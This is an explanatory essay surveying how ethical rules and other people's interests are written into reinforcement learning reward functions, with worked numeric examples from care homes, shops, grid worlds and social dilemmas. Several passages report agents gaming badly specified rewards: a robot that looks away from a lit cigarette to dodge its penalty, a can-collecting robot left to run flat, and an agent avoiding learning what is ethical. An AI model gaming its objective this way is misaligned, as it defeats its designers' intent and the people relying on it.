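# Encoding ethical rules and other people's interests in a reinforcement learning agent's reward function

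## Reward functions and what it means to put ethics into one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the reward function is the rule that sets that number. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and they now use it on language models too. Since the agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward, an obvious way to make it behave ethically is to write ethics into the reward function, by subtracting reward when the agent harms a person or breaks a rule and adding reward when it helps. The designer then has to turn moral considerations into numbers and add them to the numbers that represent the agent's task. People disagree about whether such a sum can capture what we mean by ethics, and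 much of the disagreement depends on how the sum works.

### A reward function at work

The standard mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook introduces it, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. At each time step the robot is in some state, either a high or a low battery, and picks an action. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or, if the battery is low, go back to the charger. Transition probabilities determine how likely each next state is. A search that starts on a high battery may leave it high or run it down to low, and one that starts on a low battery may run it flat, so that somebody has to rescue the robot. Each can earns a reward of 1 and each rescue a reward of −3. The same action in the same state can therefore bring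 different rewards depending on what happens next, so the full notation for the reward is R(s, a, s′), a number that depends on the state s, the action a and the next state s′.

The agent maximises its return, the sum of its rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The return is then r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. A policy is the agent's way of choosing an action in each state, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

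The textbook leaves the robot's probabilities as letters. Suppose that a search brings in 2 cans on average and a wait brings in 1, that a search on a high battery leaves it high 80% of the time, that a search on a low battery ends in a rescue 40% of the time, and that γ is 0.9. The best policy is then to search on a high battery and recharge on a low one, for an expected return of 16.95 from a high battery. Searching whatever the battery level earns 14.38. The rescue penalty of 3 is the only part of the reward that accounts for the rescuers' trouble. If the designer forgets it, searching whatever the battery level earns 17.75, and the robot learns to run its battery flat and let people carry it home.

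Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward an agent for what they want achieved, not for how it achieves it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Ethical rules fit this advice awkwardly, because a rule against theft, for example, concerns how the agent gets something. But the designer wants the rule kept for its own sake, not because it helps the agent get things efficiently, so there is some reason to include it in the reward.

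The whole method rests on the reward hypothesis, the disputed claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) credits the hypothesis to Sutton and works out the conditions under which it holds, without affirming or rejecting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, if we accept the hypothesis, a reward function can encode only goals whose parts are all comparable with one another. Some values may not be comparable, such as justice and mercy, an example Bowling and colleagues take from the philosopher Ruth Chang. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) raises a related objection from biology, that an animal has several drives at once, each with its own set point.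 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, by contrast, hold that a scalar reward (a single number) can represent weighted combinations of objectives, which is what most proposals for ethical rewards amount to. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) is a reply to them.

Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. It gets a meaning only through the ordering of behaviours that the whole reward function produces. Multiplying every reward of the can-collecting robot by ten, for example, leaves its best policy unchanged. So whether a penalty of 50 for theft is harsh or mild depends on what else the agent stands to gain.

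### From logic to rewards

Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines can behave ethically, used other methods before they used rewards. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) traces the field's rapid growth to a workshop in 2006, and *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes the field as dominated by methods based on logic. Programmers wrote ethical rules as formulas, and the machine derived from them what it ought to do. For instance, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz had a robot check a list of conditions before obeying a command, including whether obeying would violate a normative principle. MedEthEx, a program for medical decisions, started with a list of duties that could override one another and learned their order of priority from decided cases.

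Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, reviewed these systems and found that they share the weakness of needing somebody to supply the rules or duties in advance. The purely rule-based systems also cannot learn a missing rule or act sensibly while unsure which rule is right. Rules can also contradict each other. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, give the example of the robot in Isaac Asimov's fiction that stands motionless because moving either way risks breaking one of its laws.

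Abel and colleagues proposed instead that the agent maximise a "true" ethical reward function that it cannot see directly and must learn about as it acts. In their first test case, borrowed from Stuart Armstrong, the agent does not know whether the ethical act is to bake people a cake or to kill them. Baking earns 1 if it is the ethical act, and killing earns 3 if it is. The agent can also ask which is ethical. With even odds and no discounting, the expected return is 2 for asking first, 1.5 for killing straight away and 0.5 for baking straight away. It is uncomfortable that killing ranks above baking only because of the reward sizes someone chose.

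The paper, which Tennant and colleagues call seminal, appeared at AAAI's 2016 workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*. By the start of 2024 the approach had its own literature. Vishwanath and colleagues sorted that literature by which component of reinforcement learning the researchers had modified. The reward function was the most common, with 22 papers, against 8 for the policy. Knoks and Slavkovik give a rough reconstruction of the reasoning behind the trend, in which moral good and evil are further goals for a user to specify, so they can go into a separate reward function or be combined with everything else in a single one. They find this reasoning sensible but very general, and they complain that the criteria for calling the resulting behaviour moral are often unclear.

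### Preferences, interests, norms and intentions

Part of the confusion comes from conflating four things a designer might want to encode. For example, an old man in a care home might ask Ruth, the worker looking after him, for a cigarette.

The man wants the cigarette, and that is a preference, a ranking of outcomes by how much somebody wants them. Preferences can be traded off, and he might happily take a glass of whisky instead. The cigarette will also damage his lungs, which goes against his interest, meaning what is good for him whether or not he currently wants it. The home also has norms, or rules, which make actions obligatory, forbidden or permitted. It forbids smoking indoors, obliges staff to stay with a resident who smokes, and permits smoking in the garden. The indoor ban applies however badly the man wants the cigarette.

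Ruth takes him out to a bench in the garden to give him some pleasure, and she foresees that smoke will drift through another resident's window. A colleague who disliked that other resident might take him to the same bench to annoy her. Both carers would take the same action, with the same results, and follow the same rules. They would differ only in intention, which is what each acts to bring about rather than what each merely foresees.

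Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, treat intentions and norms as separate parts of how people judge one another's conduct. They say an intention helps settle which consequences belong to the agent. They regard norms as neither ironclad rules nor utilities. Some norms work like taboos, where all that matters is not violating them, and others are more like aspirations, which a person can fulfil to a greater or lesser degree. For simple cases, they offer a logical form in which an action or state of affairs is obligatory (O), permitted (P) or forbidden (F) if condition C holds. The home's smoking ban would be written as "indoors → F(smoke)", a formula that contains no quantity.

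Knoks and Slavkovik likewise distinguish right and wrong from good and bad. Goodness, unlike rightness, comes in degrees. They also distinguish morality from self-interest, since the action that is best for an agent can be one it morally ought not to take.

### The combined reward

Now give Ruth's job to a robot that learns by reinforcement. Its designer might write

R = R_own + w·R_others + λ·R_rules

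where R_own is the reward for the robot's own task, say finishing its rounds on time. R_others stands for what happens to other people, and the social weight w fixes how much that counts. At w = 0 the robot is indifferent to the residents. At w = 1 a unit of loss to them weighs as much as a unit of its own. R_rules records the keeping or breaking of rules, in the simplest version −1 for each violation, and λ is the rule weight. The name for turning several rewards into one number is scalarisation, and a weighted sum is the most common way of doing it.

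Suppose that letting the man smoke in his room saves the robot time worth 5, leaves the residents worse off by 4 in total, and breaks one rule. The reward for that step is 5 − 4w − λ, which is 1 when w = 0.5 and λ = 2. If all three parts of the reward use the same discount factor, they also add up over time, so the total return is the robot's own return plus w times the others' return plus λ times the return from rules.

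The formula doesn't specify whether R_others stands for people's preferences or their interests. The man's cigarette is a gain if the designer counts what he wants and a loss if the designer counts the harm to his lungs. The formula also has no term for intention. R depends only on the state, the action and the next state, which were the same for both carers on the garden bench, so both get the same reward whatever they intended.

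The literature separates the designer's work into two tasks. In reward specification, the designer decides which acts in which states count as violations or good deeds and assigns a number to each. In ethical embedding, the designer combines these ethical rewards with the agent's own goal, which for a weighted sum means choosing w and λ. Either task can fail even if the other is done well. The designer may describe indoor smoking perfectly but give the rule so little weight that finishing a round quickly always earns more reward. Even with enough weight, a badly specified rule can fail, as when a robot that loses reward whenever it sees a lit cigarette avoids the penalty by looking away. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case in which the agent has to respect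 several moral values at once while pursuing its individual objective.

### The shop

The care home example is too complex to work through with actual numbers, but Arnold and colleagues provide a simpler one. It is useful well beyond its original purpose, which was to argue that a system using inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from observed behaviour) will pick up bad behaviour if it learns from a badly behaved agent.

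An agent with 50 dollars is in a shop with a trinket on a shelf. The trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent, which can pick it up, put it down, buy it or leave. The state records where the trinket is, whether the agent has paid for it and whether the agent is still in the shop. Leaving with the trinket without paying is shoplifting, and the shop catches the agent with a probability that Arnold and colleagues call small but don't specify. The reward function subtracts 0.1 for each step in the shop. When the agent leaves, the function adds 60 if the agent has the trinket, subtracts 30 if the agent bought it, and subtracts 100 if the shop caught the agent stealing.

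| What happens | Value | Price | Punishment | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up, buy, leave | +60 | −30 | 0 | −0.2 | 29.8 |
| Pick up, leave without paying, escape | +60 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 59.9 |
| Pick up, leave without paying, get caught | +60 | 0 | −100 | −0.1 | −40.1 |

The totals are undiscounted and count a step only if the agent is still in the shop at the end of it. The last two rows are the two possible results of stealing. If p is the probability of getting caught, stealing has an expected return of 59.9 − 100p, while buying has a certain return of 29.8. These figures follow a literal reading of the list of rewards, in which a caught thief still collects the trinket's value. If the shop took the trinket back, the expected return of stealing would be 59.9 − 160p.

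Every number in the table belongs to R_own. The agent loses the 100 only if someone catches it, so the 100 is a risk to the agent and not a penalty for breaking a rule. The sum leaves out the shopkeeper, who has received nothing for a 30-dollar trinket in the last two rows.

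## Adding other people's interests to the reward

The obvious way to include the shopkeeper's interests in the shoplifting agent's reward is to add a term, R_others, with weight w. Suppose the shopkeeper loses 30 when the agent steals and breaks even when it buys, and the shop catches one thief in ten. Stealing then has an expected return of 49.9 − 30w and buying has 29.8, so the agent buys when w is above 0.67.

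If the agent is sure to escape, however, w has to be slightly more than 1 to deter theft. At w = 1 the agent still steals, because skipping the till saves a little time and gives a total reward of 29.9, compared with 29.8 for paying. Theft moves 30 dollars from one person to another, which barely changes a sum that weights both people equally. So R_others accounts for what the shopkeeper loses, but not for anything else that might be wrong with stealing.

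### Considerate agents

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, gave each person a separate weight, which they call a caring coefficient. When everybody acts at the same time, the acting agent's reward is

r = α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + αₙrₙ

where r₁ is its own reward and the other terms are its best estimates of what the others receive. With one other agent and α₁ = 1, α₂ is the social weight w.

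They tested the formula in a grid world where two agents each have to collect wood, a hammer and the only key, make a box in a factory and leave. Each step lowers the reward by 1. The first agent learns while the second follows a fixed policy.

| Social weight | First agent's return | Second agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
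| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest weights, the first agent leaves without returning the key. Returning it takes one extra step and saves the second agent 90 steps, so the first agent returns it at any weight above 1/90. At weights above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which adds 8 steps for the first agent and saves the second 8.

Most of the paper is about people who come later. The agent works alone, and when it finishes in some state s′ it earns an extra α₂V(s′), discounted, where V(s′) is the return that others can expect if they start from s′. This rewards the agent for leaving the world in a state where others can reach their own goals. The method needs only a probability distribution over possible Vs, so those people don't have to be identified in advance.

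In one example, several agents want to play with a doll, and each loses 1 for every step it takes. If the reward uses the average V, the acting agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. If it uses the lowest V, the agent leaves the doll where the longest walk any of the others must take is as short as possible. A third version replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent loses reward for making anyone worse off but gains nothing for making them better off. The agent then leaves the doll where it found it, because moving the doll would harm one of the others. The designer can switch between these quite different views of what we owe each other by changing one term.

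If the others' prospects are bad, this method lets the agent avoid the bad reward by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if each of its own steps gives it a negative reward, there is no discounting and finishing is always possible.

### Envy and guilt

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, started from a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who wanted to explain why people in laboratory games often turn down money to avoid unequal results. For agent i in a group of N, it is

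Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over the other agents j. The α term subtracts reward when others have more than the agent, and the β term subtracts reward when they have less. Hughes and colleagues liken the two to envy and guilt.

With only two agents, the formula gives the other's reward a positive social weight when an agent is ahead and a negative one when it is behind. An agent that is ahead maximises (1 − β)rᵢ + βrⱼ, and one that is behind maximises (1 + α)rᵢ − αrⱼ. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which give a social weight, relative to the agent's own reward, of about 0.05 when it is ahead and −0.83 when it is behind.

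The penalties from a weight as small as 0.05 add up. Agents find apples at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals that fade gradually, and a lead of one apple slightly reduces the agent's reward at every later step. If the totals fade by 5% a step, the lead reduces the reward by 20β altogether, which at β = 0.05 equals the reward for the apple.

The experiments used two games for groups of five agents, in which each apple earns a reward of 1. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games an agent can fine another, in which case it loses 1 and its target loses 50. Ordinary selfish learners did badly at both games.

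In Cleanup, when all five agents had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned and the group collected far more apples. The envy term did not help. In Harvest, the guilt term helped only slightly, but the envy term helped a lot. One agent with the envy term was enough, because it fined the others for overpicking. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. The terms seem to work largely by penalising behaviour immediately, long before it does its real harm.

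It's doubtful whether the envy term belongs under R_others. The fines in Harvest destroyed a large part of what the group had gained. In a side experiment, an agent with fewer apples could press a button that removed the other agent's uncollected apples, with no benefit to itself. Agents with the envy term pressed it. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many think it is no improvement for anyone. Selfish agents can exploit agents that have the guilt term, so that term works only if most of the group has it.

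A simpler idea is to give every agent the group's total reward. Hughes and colleagues reject it partly because an agent in a large group then gets most of its reward for what others did, which makes it hard to learn which of its own actions helped.

### Social value orientation

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed a measure from psychology, social value orientation, which describes how a person likes to split rewards with others. They turn the split into an angle,

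θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

and give the agent r − w·|θ* − θ|, where θ* is the angle it aims for. Here w multiplies the gap between the two angles, not the others' reward. An agent with a target of 0° wants everything for itself, one with 45° wants equal shares, and one with 90° wants everything to go to the others. Psychologists also recognise a competitive orientation, which *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) defines as maximising the difference between one's own outcome and other people's.

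The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards. An agent that aims for 45° meets that target whether everybody gets 1 or everybody gets 100, and it prefers 100 only because its own reward is higher.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents to play Cleanup and a version of Harvest in groups of five. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. Equality is measured from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all agents get the same amount.

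| Population | Harvest: total return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations of pure altruists earned a lot but shared it very unequally. Pure altruists are rewarded only when other agents eat apples, but some agents still have to eat them, and in practice a few specialised in eating while the rest worked for them. The varied populations mostly avoided this. In Cleanup, the varied populations earned over three times as much as the altruists, though results differed widely between runs. The comparison is slightly unfair to the 45° populations, because McKee and colleagues chose w by testing what worked best for altruists.

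Both methods assume that agents can see each other's rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) drops this assumption and compares agents that see the true rewards with agents that don't. In the tests that varied the size of the group, agents that saw the rewards always achieved the highest total. The agents that did best on a measure that also penalises leaving anyone with very little were always ones that didn't see the rewards. Unequal shares were still a problem. With one setting of social value orientation, five agents collected 1,710 apples in Cleanup, but one of them got nothing.

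### Moral agents against a selfish one

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared several moral rewards in much simpler games. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. The agents had one of these rewards in place of the ordinary payoff:

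- utilitarian: the sum of both payoffs
- equality: 1 minus the difference between the payoffs divided by their sum
- deontological: −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round
- kindness: +5 for cooperating
- mixed: equality and kindness, weighted equally

Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds, and Tennant and colleagues repeated this 100 times. By the end, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always cooperated with one another and with a selfish agent, which always defected against them.

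Always cooperating is optimal for the utilitarian agent, whose reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperating raises that sum from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 4 to 5 if the other player defects. If the reward were instead the agent's own payoff plus w times the other player's, cooperating would still be optimal for any w above 0.5. The deontological agent's norm forbids defecting only against a cooperator, so against a constant defector its reward is 0 whether it cooperates or defects. It presumably cooperates there because of how the program breaks ties.

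The equality agent was harder to exploit, but also less cooperative. It always ended up in mutual defection with the selfish agent, and did so half the time with a copy of itself. Its reward is 1 whether both players cooperate and get 3 or both defect and get 2. With longer training it slowly learned to cooperate, so Tennant and colleagues attribute the defections to unfinished learning.

How badly the moral agents fared depended on the game. The selfish agent exploited them in a little over half the runs of the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst result for both players. It cooperated with them in over 55% of runs of the Stag Hunt, where nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) uses a measure of how strongly a game's payoffs encourage self-directed play, and derives conditions under which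 such dilemmas have a solution.

One way to address the exploitation problem is to make the agent respond to how others behave. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built agents that start by cooperating, stop when another player takes advantage of them and later try to return to cooperation. A fixed social weight can't do this by itself, because it weights the other player's payoff the same whatever that player has done. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, later moved from studying pairs of agents to studying mixed populations. Researchers have also used moral rewards of this type to fine-tune language models.

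### Sum, minimum or product

When an action affects several people, the designer needs a welfare function, a rule that combines their gains and losses into one number. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the sum and the minimum are equal when there is only one agent, so the designer never has to choose between them in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose one action gives two people 10 and 0, and another gives them 4 each. The sum is higher for the first action (10 versus 8), but the minimum is higher for the second (4 versus 0), and so is the product (16 versus 0). Economists call the sum, minimum and product utilitarian, Rawlsian (after the philosopher John Rawls) and Nash welfare, respectively.

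All three have awkward consequences. The sum is the same however a given total is divided. The minimum depends only on the worst-off person's payoff, so it is the same for (4, 4) and (4, 400). *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) mentions leximin, a family of functions that avoids this by comparing the next-worst-off person when the worst-off are tied. The product depends on where zero is set. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a safety benchmark based on game theory, subtracts the lowest payoff each player could get from that player's payoff. In our example the lowest payoffs are 4 for the first person and 0 for the second, so after subtraction both outcomes have a product of 0 and the preference for (4, 4) disappears.

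One compromise is the generalised Gini function, which *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses. It sorts people from worst-off to best-off and gives more weight to those at the bottom. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives the minimum. In our example, the two outcomes tie when the worse-off person has 60% of the weight. Someone still has to choose the weights, and *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) notes that economists have long recognised that choosing any welfare function takes a value judgement. However, the choice of welfare function made little difference in GT-HarmBench's games, so its main results use only the sum.

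*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) describes agents called RAWL·E, whose reward depends partly on the group's minimum well-being. Four agents forage for berries, which they can eat or throw to one another. In one scenario, each can pick only from its own allotment, and some allotments grow more than others. A RAWL·E agent gains 0.4 when it improves the well-being of whoever is worst off, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't. Well-being is roughly how long an agent could survive on its health and berries.

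In 2,000 test episodes of the allotment scenario, the worst-off agent's well-being averaged 10.82 in groups of RAWL·E agents and 7.18 in groups of ordinary agents. Total well-being was also higher, at 59.80 compared with 51.50. But the RAWL·E agents didn't eat significantly more berries, and they survived for 48.19 steps instead of 47.36, out of a maximum of 50. To stop RAWL·E agents from just earning more reward, Woodgate and colleagues cut their reward for finding or eating a berry from 1 to 0.8, but kept the reward for throwing one at 0.5. This change alone makes throwing more attractive, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the concern for the worst-off.

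Over longer periods, who is worst off depends on what people have already received. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) describes methods that therefore track the whole past.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for the sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences between risky options obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which means that we can assign the person a utility function Uᵢ whose expected value they maximise. It assumes the same of the preferences we adopt on behalf of the group. Finally, it assumes that if every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility is, up to a constant,

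W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

If the group must also prefer an option whenever some members prefer it and nobody objects, we can choose weights that are all positive.

In outline, the proof first uses the last assumption to show that W can depend only on the members' utilities. All the utilities are expected values, so a fifty-fifty gamble between two options lies halfway between them on every member's scale and on the group's. W must therefore be a linear function of the members' utilities, because only linear functions preserve all these midpoints.

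To see what goes wrong with other functions, suppose an agent can either give two people 4 each or flip a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Both people prefer the flip, because each expects 5 from it. But an agent whose reward is the minimum of the two amounts would give them 4 each, against both their wishes, because the minimum is 0 however the coin lands. An agent whose reward is the sum would choose the flip, which gives a total of 10 instead of 8.

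The theorem is especially relevant to reinforcement learning because an agent that maximises expected return already behaves as the assumption about the group requires. A designer who wants such an agent to respect unanimous preferences has to use a weighted sum. (This gets more complicated over time, because people may discount the future at different rates.)

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption about the group. The sum is the same whether we flip the coin or give 10 to the first person, yet the flip seems fairer because it gives the second person a chance. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that people care about having a fair chance, so their utilities should include it. Amartya Sen objected that the Uᵢ describe how people choose between gambles and may not measure how well off they are. I find Sen's objection hard to answer when the agent is meant to serve people's interests.

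### Comparing one person's gains with another's

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Expected utility theory lets us multiply all of a person's utilities by 3, or add 10 to them, without changing any choice the person would make. So observing people's choices can't tell us which scale is right, and the scale can reverse the group's decision:

| Welfare function | Original: (10, 0) or (4, 4) | Second person × 3: (10, 0) or (4, 12) | Second person + 10: (10, 10) or (4, 14) |
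|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 beats 8 | 16 beats 10 | 20 beats 18 |
| Minimum | 4 beats 0 | 4 beats 0 | 10 beats 4 |
| Product | 16 beats 0 | 48 beats 0 | 100 beats 56 |

Tripling the second person's utilities changes the choice that maximizes the sum to the second option. Adding 10 to them changes the choice that maximizes the minimum or the product to the first. Maximizing the sum requires a unit that is the same for everyone, and maximizing the minimum requires knowing who is worse off than whom. Maximizing the product requires no common unit, but it requires a meaningful zero for each person.

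When an agent's reward includes another person's reward multiplied by a weight, caring more about that person has the same effect as believing that they have more at stake. In an example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the shortest way to an exit runs through a garden, and its owner loses 20 whenever somebody walks through. The agent takes the short cut if it gives the owner a weight of 0 and walks around at a weight of 1. At 10, it spends 50 on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too. But if the owner's rewards were all ten times larger, the agent would build the same fence at a weight of 1. Owners who report their own losses also have a reason to exaggerate. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and suggest adjusting the weights to compensate, but say that the right values may be hard to find.

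A common reply is to put everyone on the same scale, with 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best. In the original example this produces a tie, since each option is one person's best and the other's worst. It also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, which is often false. A better reply is that rough comparisons are often good enough. In the experiment with the key, an agent with a social weight of 0.5 would return the key even if it had overestimated the other's rewards by a factor of 2 or underestimated them by a factor of 40. Few people would doubt that it is worth giving up one step of their own time to save someone else ninety.

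### Whose preferences count

The designer also has to decide whom to include, since anyone left out has a weight of zero. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues would include natural processes such as waterways as well as other agents. The effect of the number of people depends on how their interests are combined. Hughes and colleagues average over the others, as do McKee and colleagues, whereas Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add them up. If one person in a hundred loses 50, the sum falls by 50 but the average falls by only 0.5, so averaging can lead the agent to almost ignore serious harm to one person. With a sum, the interests of a large group can far outweigh the agent's own task.

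It is less clear who should set the weights. Tennant and colleagues treat the question of whose values to use as outside the scope of their paper on hybrid approaches. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) objects that a "beneficial" agent would need to know which of a person's values to favour and which to discount. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning the weights from people's comparisons of different behaviours. Their method groups people with similar priorities and learns a set of weights and a policy for each group. It assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and disagree mainly on how important it is. This works well for a personal assistant, which can use the policy for its owner's group. But a robot that serves a whole care home has to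 follow one policy in the shared lounge, so somebody still has to decide which group's policy it follows there.

People's preferences can also be mistaken. Harsanyi proposed counting the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. That would be enough if the old man didn't know that smoking was bad for him, but he may know and want the cigarette anyway. The agent can also be mistaken about what people want. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) have the agent estimate another's reward by imagining itself in the other's position, which works only if the two want some of the same things. Other methods infer preferences from behaviour and may mistake a person's means for their ends. Rewarding the agent for leaving people able to pursue their goals avoids some of these problems. A robot rewarded this way might keep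 the garden door unlocked and let the old man decide, but it would still need to estimate which abilities matter to him.

Malicious preferences are harder to handle. Suppose ten residents would each gain 1 from seeing an eleventh ridiculed, and the eleventh would lose 8. The ridicule would raise the sum by 2. Harsanyi thought we should exclude preferences based on malice or envy. Critics reply that the exclusion is itself a moral judgement, which the sum was supposed to make unnecessary. A utilitarian could instead count the residents' amusement and argue that ridicule does more harm than the example allows, because everyone in the home would start to worry about being next. That may well be true, but the eleventh resident's protection would still depend on the size of the audience. A designer who wants to rule out the ridicule however many people enjoy it cannot do so by choosing w.

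## Adding ethical rules to the reward, and how large the penalty must be

A rule against ridicule would protect the eleventh resident more directly. With ten onlookers and w = 1, the ridicule raises the sum of everyone's interests by 2, so any rule weight λ above 2 prevents it. With a hundred onlookers, the sum rises by 92, so λ must be above 92. The weight therefore has to exceed the largest gain the agent will encounter from breaking the rule. The designer also has to know which acts are wrong before choosing the weight.

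### Ethics as something to find out

Abel and colleagues left the agent to learn the true ethical reward function. They made this function a hidden part of the state, which turns the Markov decision process into a partially observable one. The agent no longer sees the state directly. It receives observations that depend on the state, and chooses each action based on everything it has observed so far. The agent can then be uncertain about the true ethical reward function just as it can be uncertain about whether there is a fire behind a door.

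The version by Abel and colleagues solves a problem in an earlier proposal by Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong's agent maximises an average of the candidate utility functions, weighted by how likely each one currently seems, so the average changes whenever the agent learns something. Such an agent may avoid finding out what is ethical, because it can predict that the answer would make it act badly by its current average. In the version by Abel and colleagues, the objective stays fixed and only the agent's estimate of it changes, so avoiding information can't make the objective easier to satisfy.

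Much then depends on the numbers in their Cake or Death example. Let p be the probability that baking is the ethical act, so that baking has an expected return of p and killing has an expected return of 3(1 − p). If asking doesn't reduce the return, asking first is the best policy for any p. But if there is nobody to ask, the agent kills whenever p is below 0.75, even if it is 74% sure that killing is wrong.

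One reason is that the reward function contains no penalty for killing when killing is wrong. If we add a penalty of size k, killing is worse than baking only when k is above (3 − 4p)/p, where p is the probability the agent assigns to killing being wrong. The penalty has to be above 2 when p is 0.5, above 26 when p is 0.1, and above 296 when p is 0.01.

The calculation also assumes that the 1 for cake and the 3 for killing are on the same scale. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) point out in *Reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty* that we can weight rival moral theories by how strongly we believe them only if the theories share a scale, and that it is often unclear how to construct one. If one unit in the theory that favours killing were worth ten units in the other theory, the agent would kill unless it was about 97% sure that baking was right.

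In Abel and colleagues' other test, the Burning Room, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or about the robot. If there is a fire, the short way leads through it and destroys the robot 70% of the time. The long way avoids the fire, but the object burns 5% of the time. The robot can ask the person which they care about more, for a penalty of 0.5.

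| In a fire | The object matters more | The robot matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Take the short way | 6.5 | −11 |
| Take the long way | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Ask, then take the better way | 6.0 | 5.2 |

The figures here are Abel and colleagues', without discounting. They conclude that in a fire the robot should ask first, but asking is best only if the robot initially assigns a probability between about 63% and 97% to the object mattering more. At even odds, asking earns 5.6 on average, while taking the long way without asking earns 5.7.

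Abel and colleagues consider the agent safer because it asks only when asking loses it little enough reward. For example, it wouldn't perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical. This holds as long as the experiments already look terrible on average across the reward functions the agent considers possible. An agent that started with even odds, as in Cake or Death, would not have this protection.

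### Copying what people do

Asking is also slow when there are thousands of small things to learn. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted the designer of a supermarket robot to be able to program the shopping without also programming what to do about lost children and wet floors. Their method, ethics shaping, assumes that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. It can therefore use recordings of people strolling around a shopping district, even if none of them is doing the robot's task.

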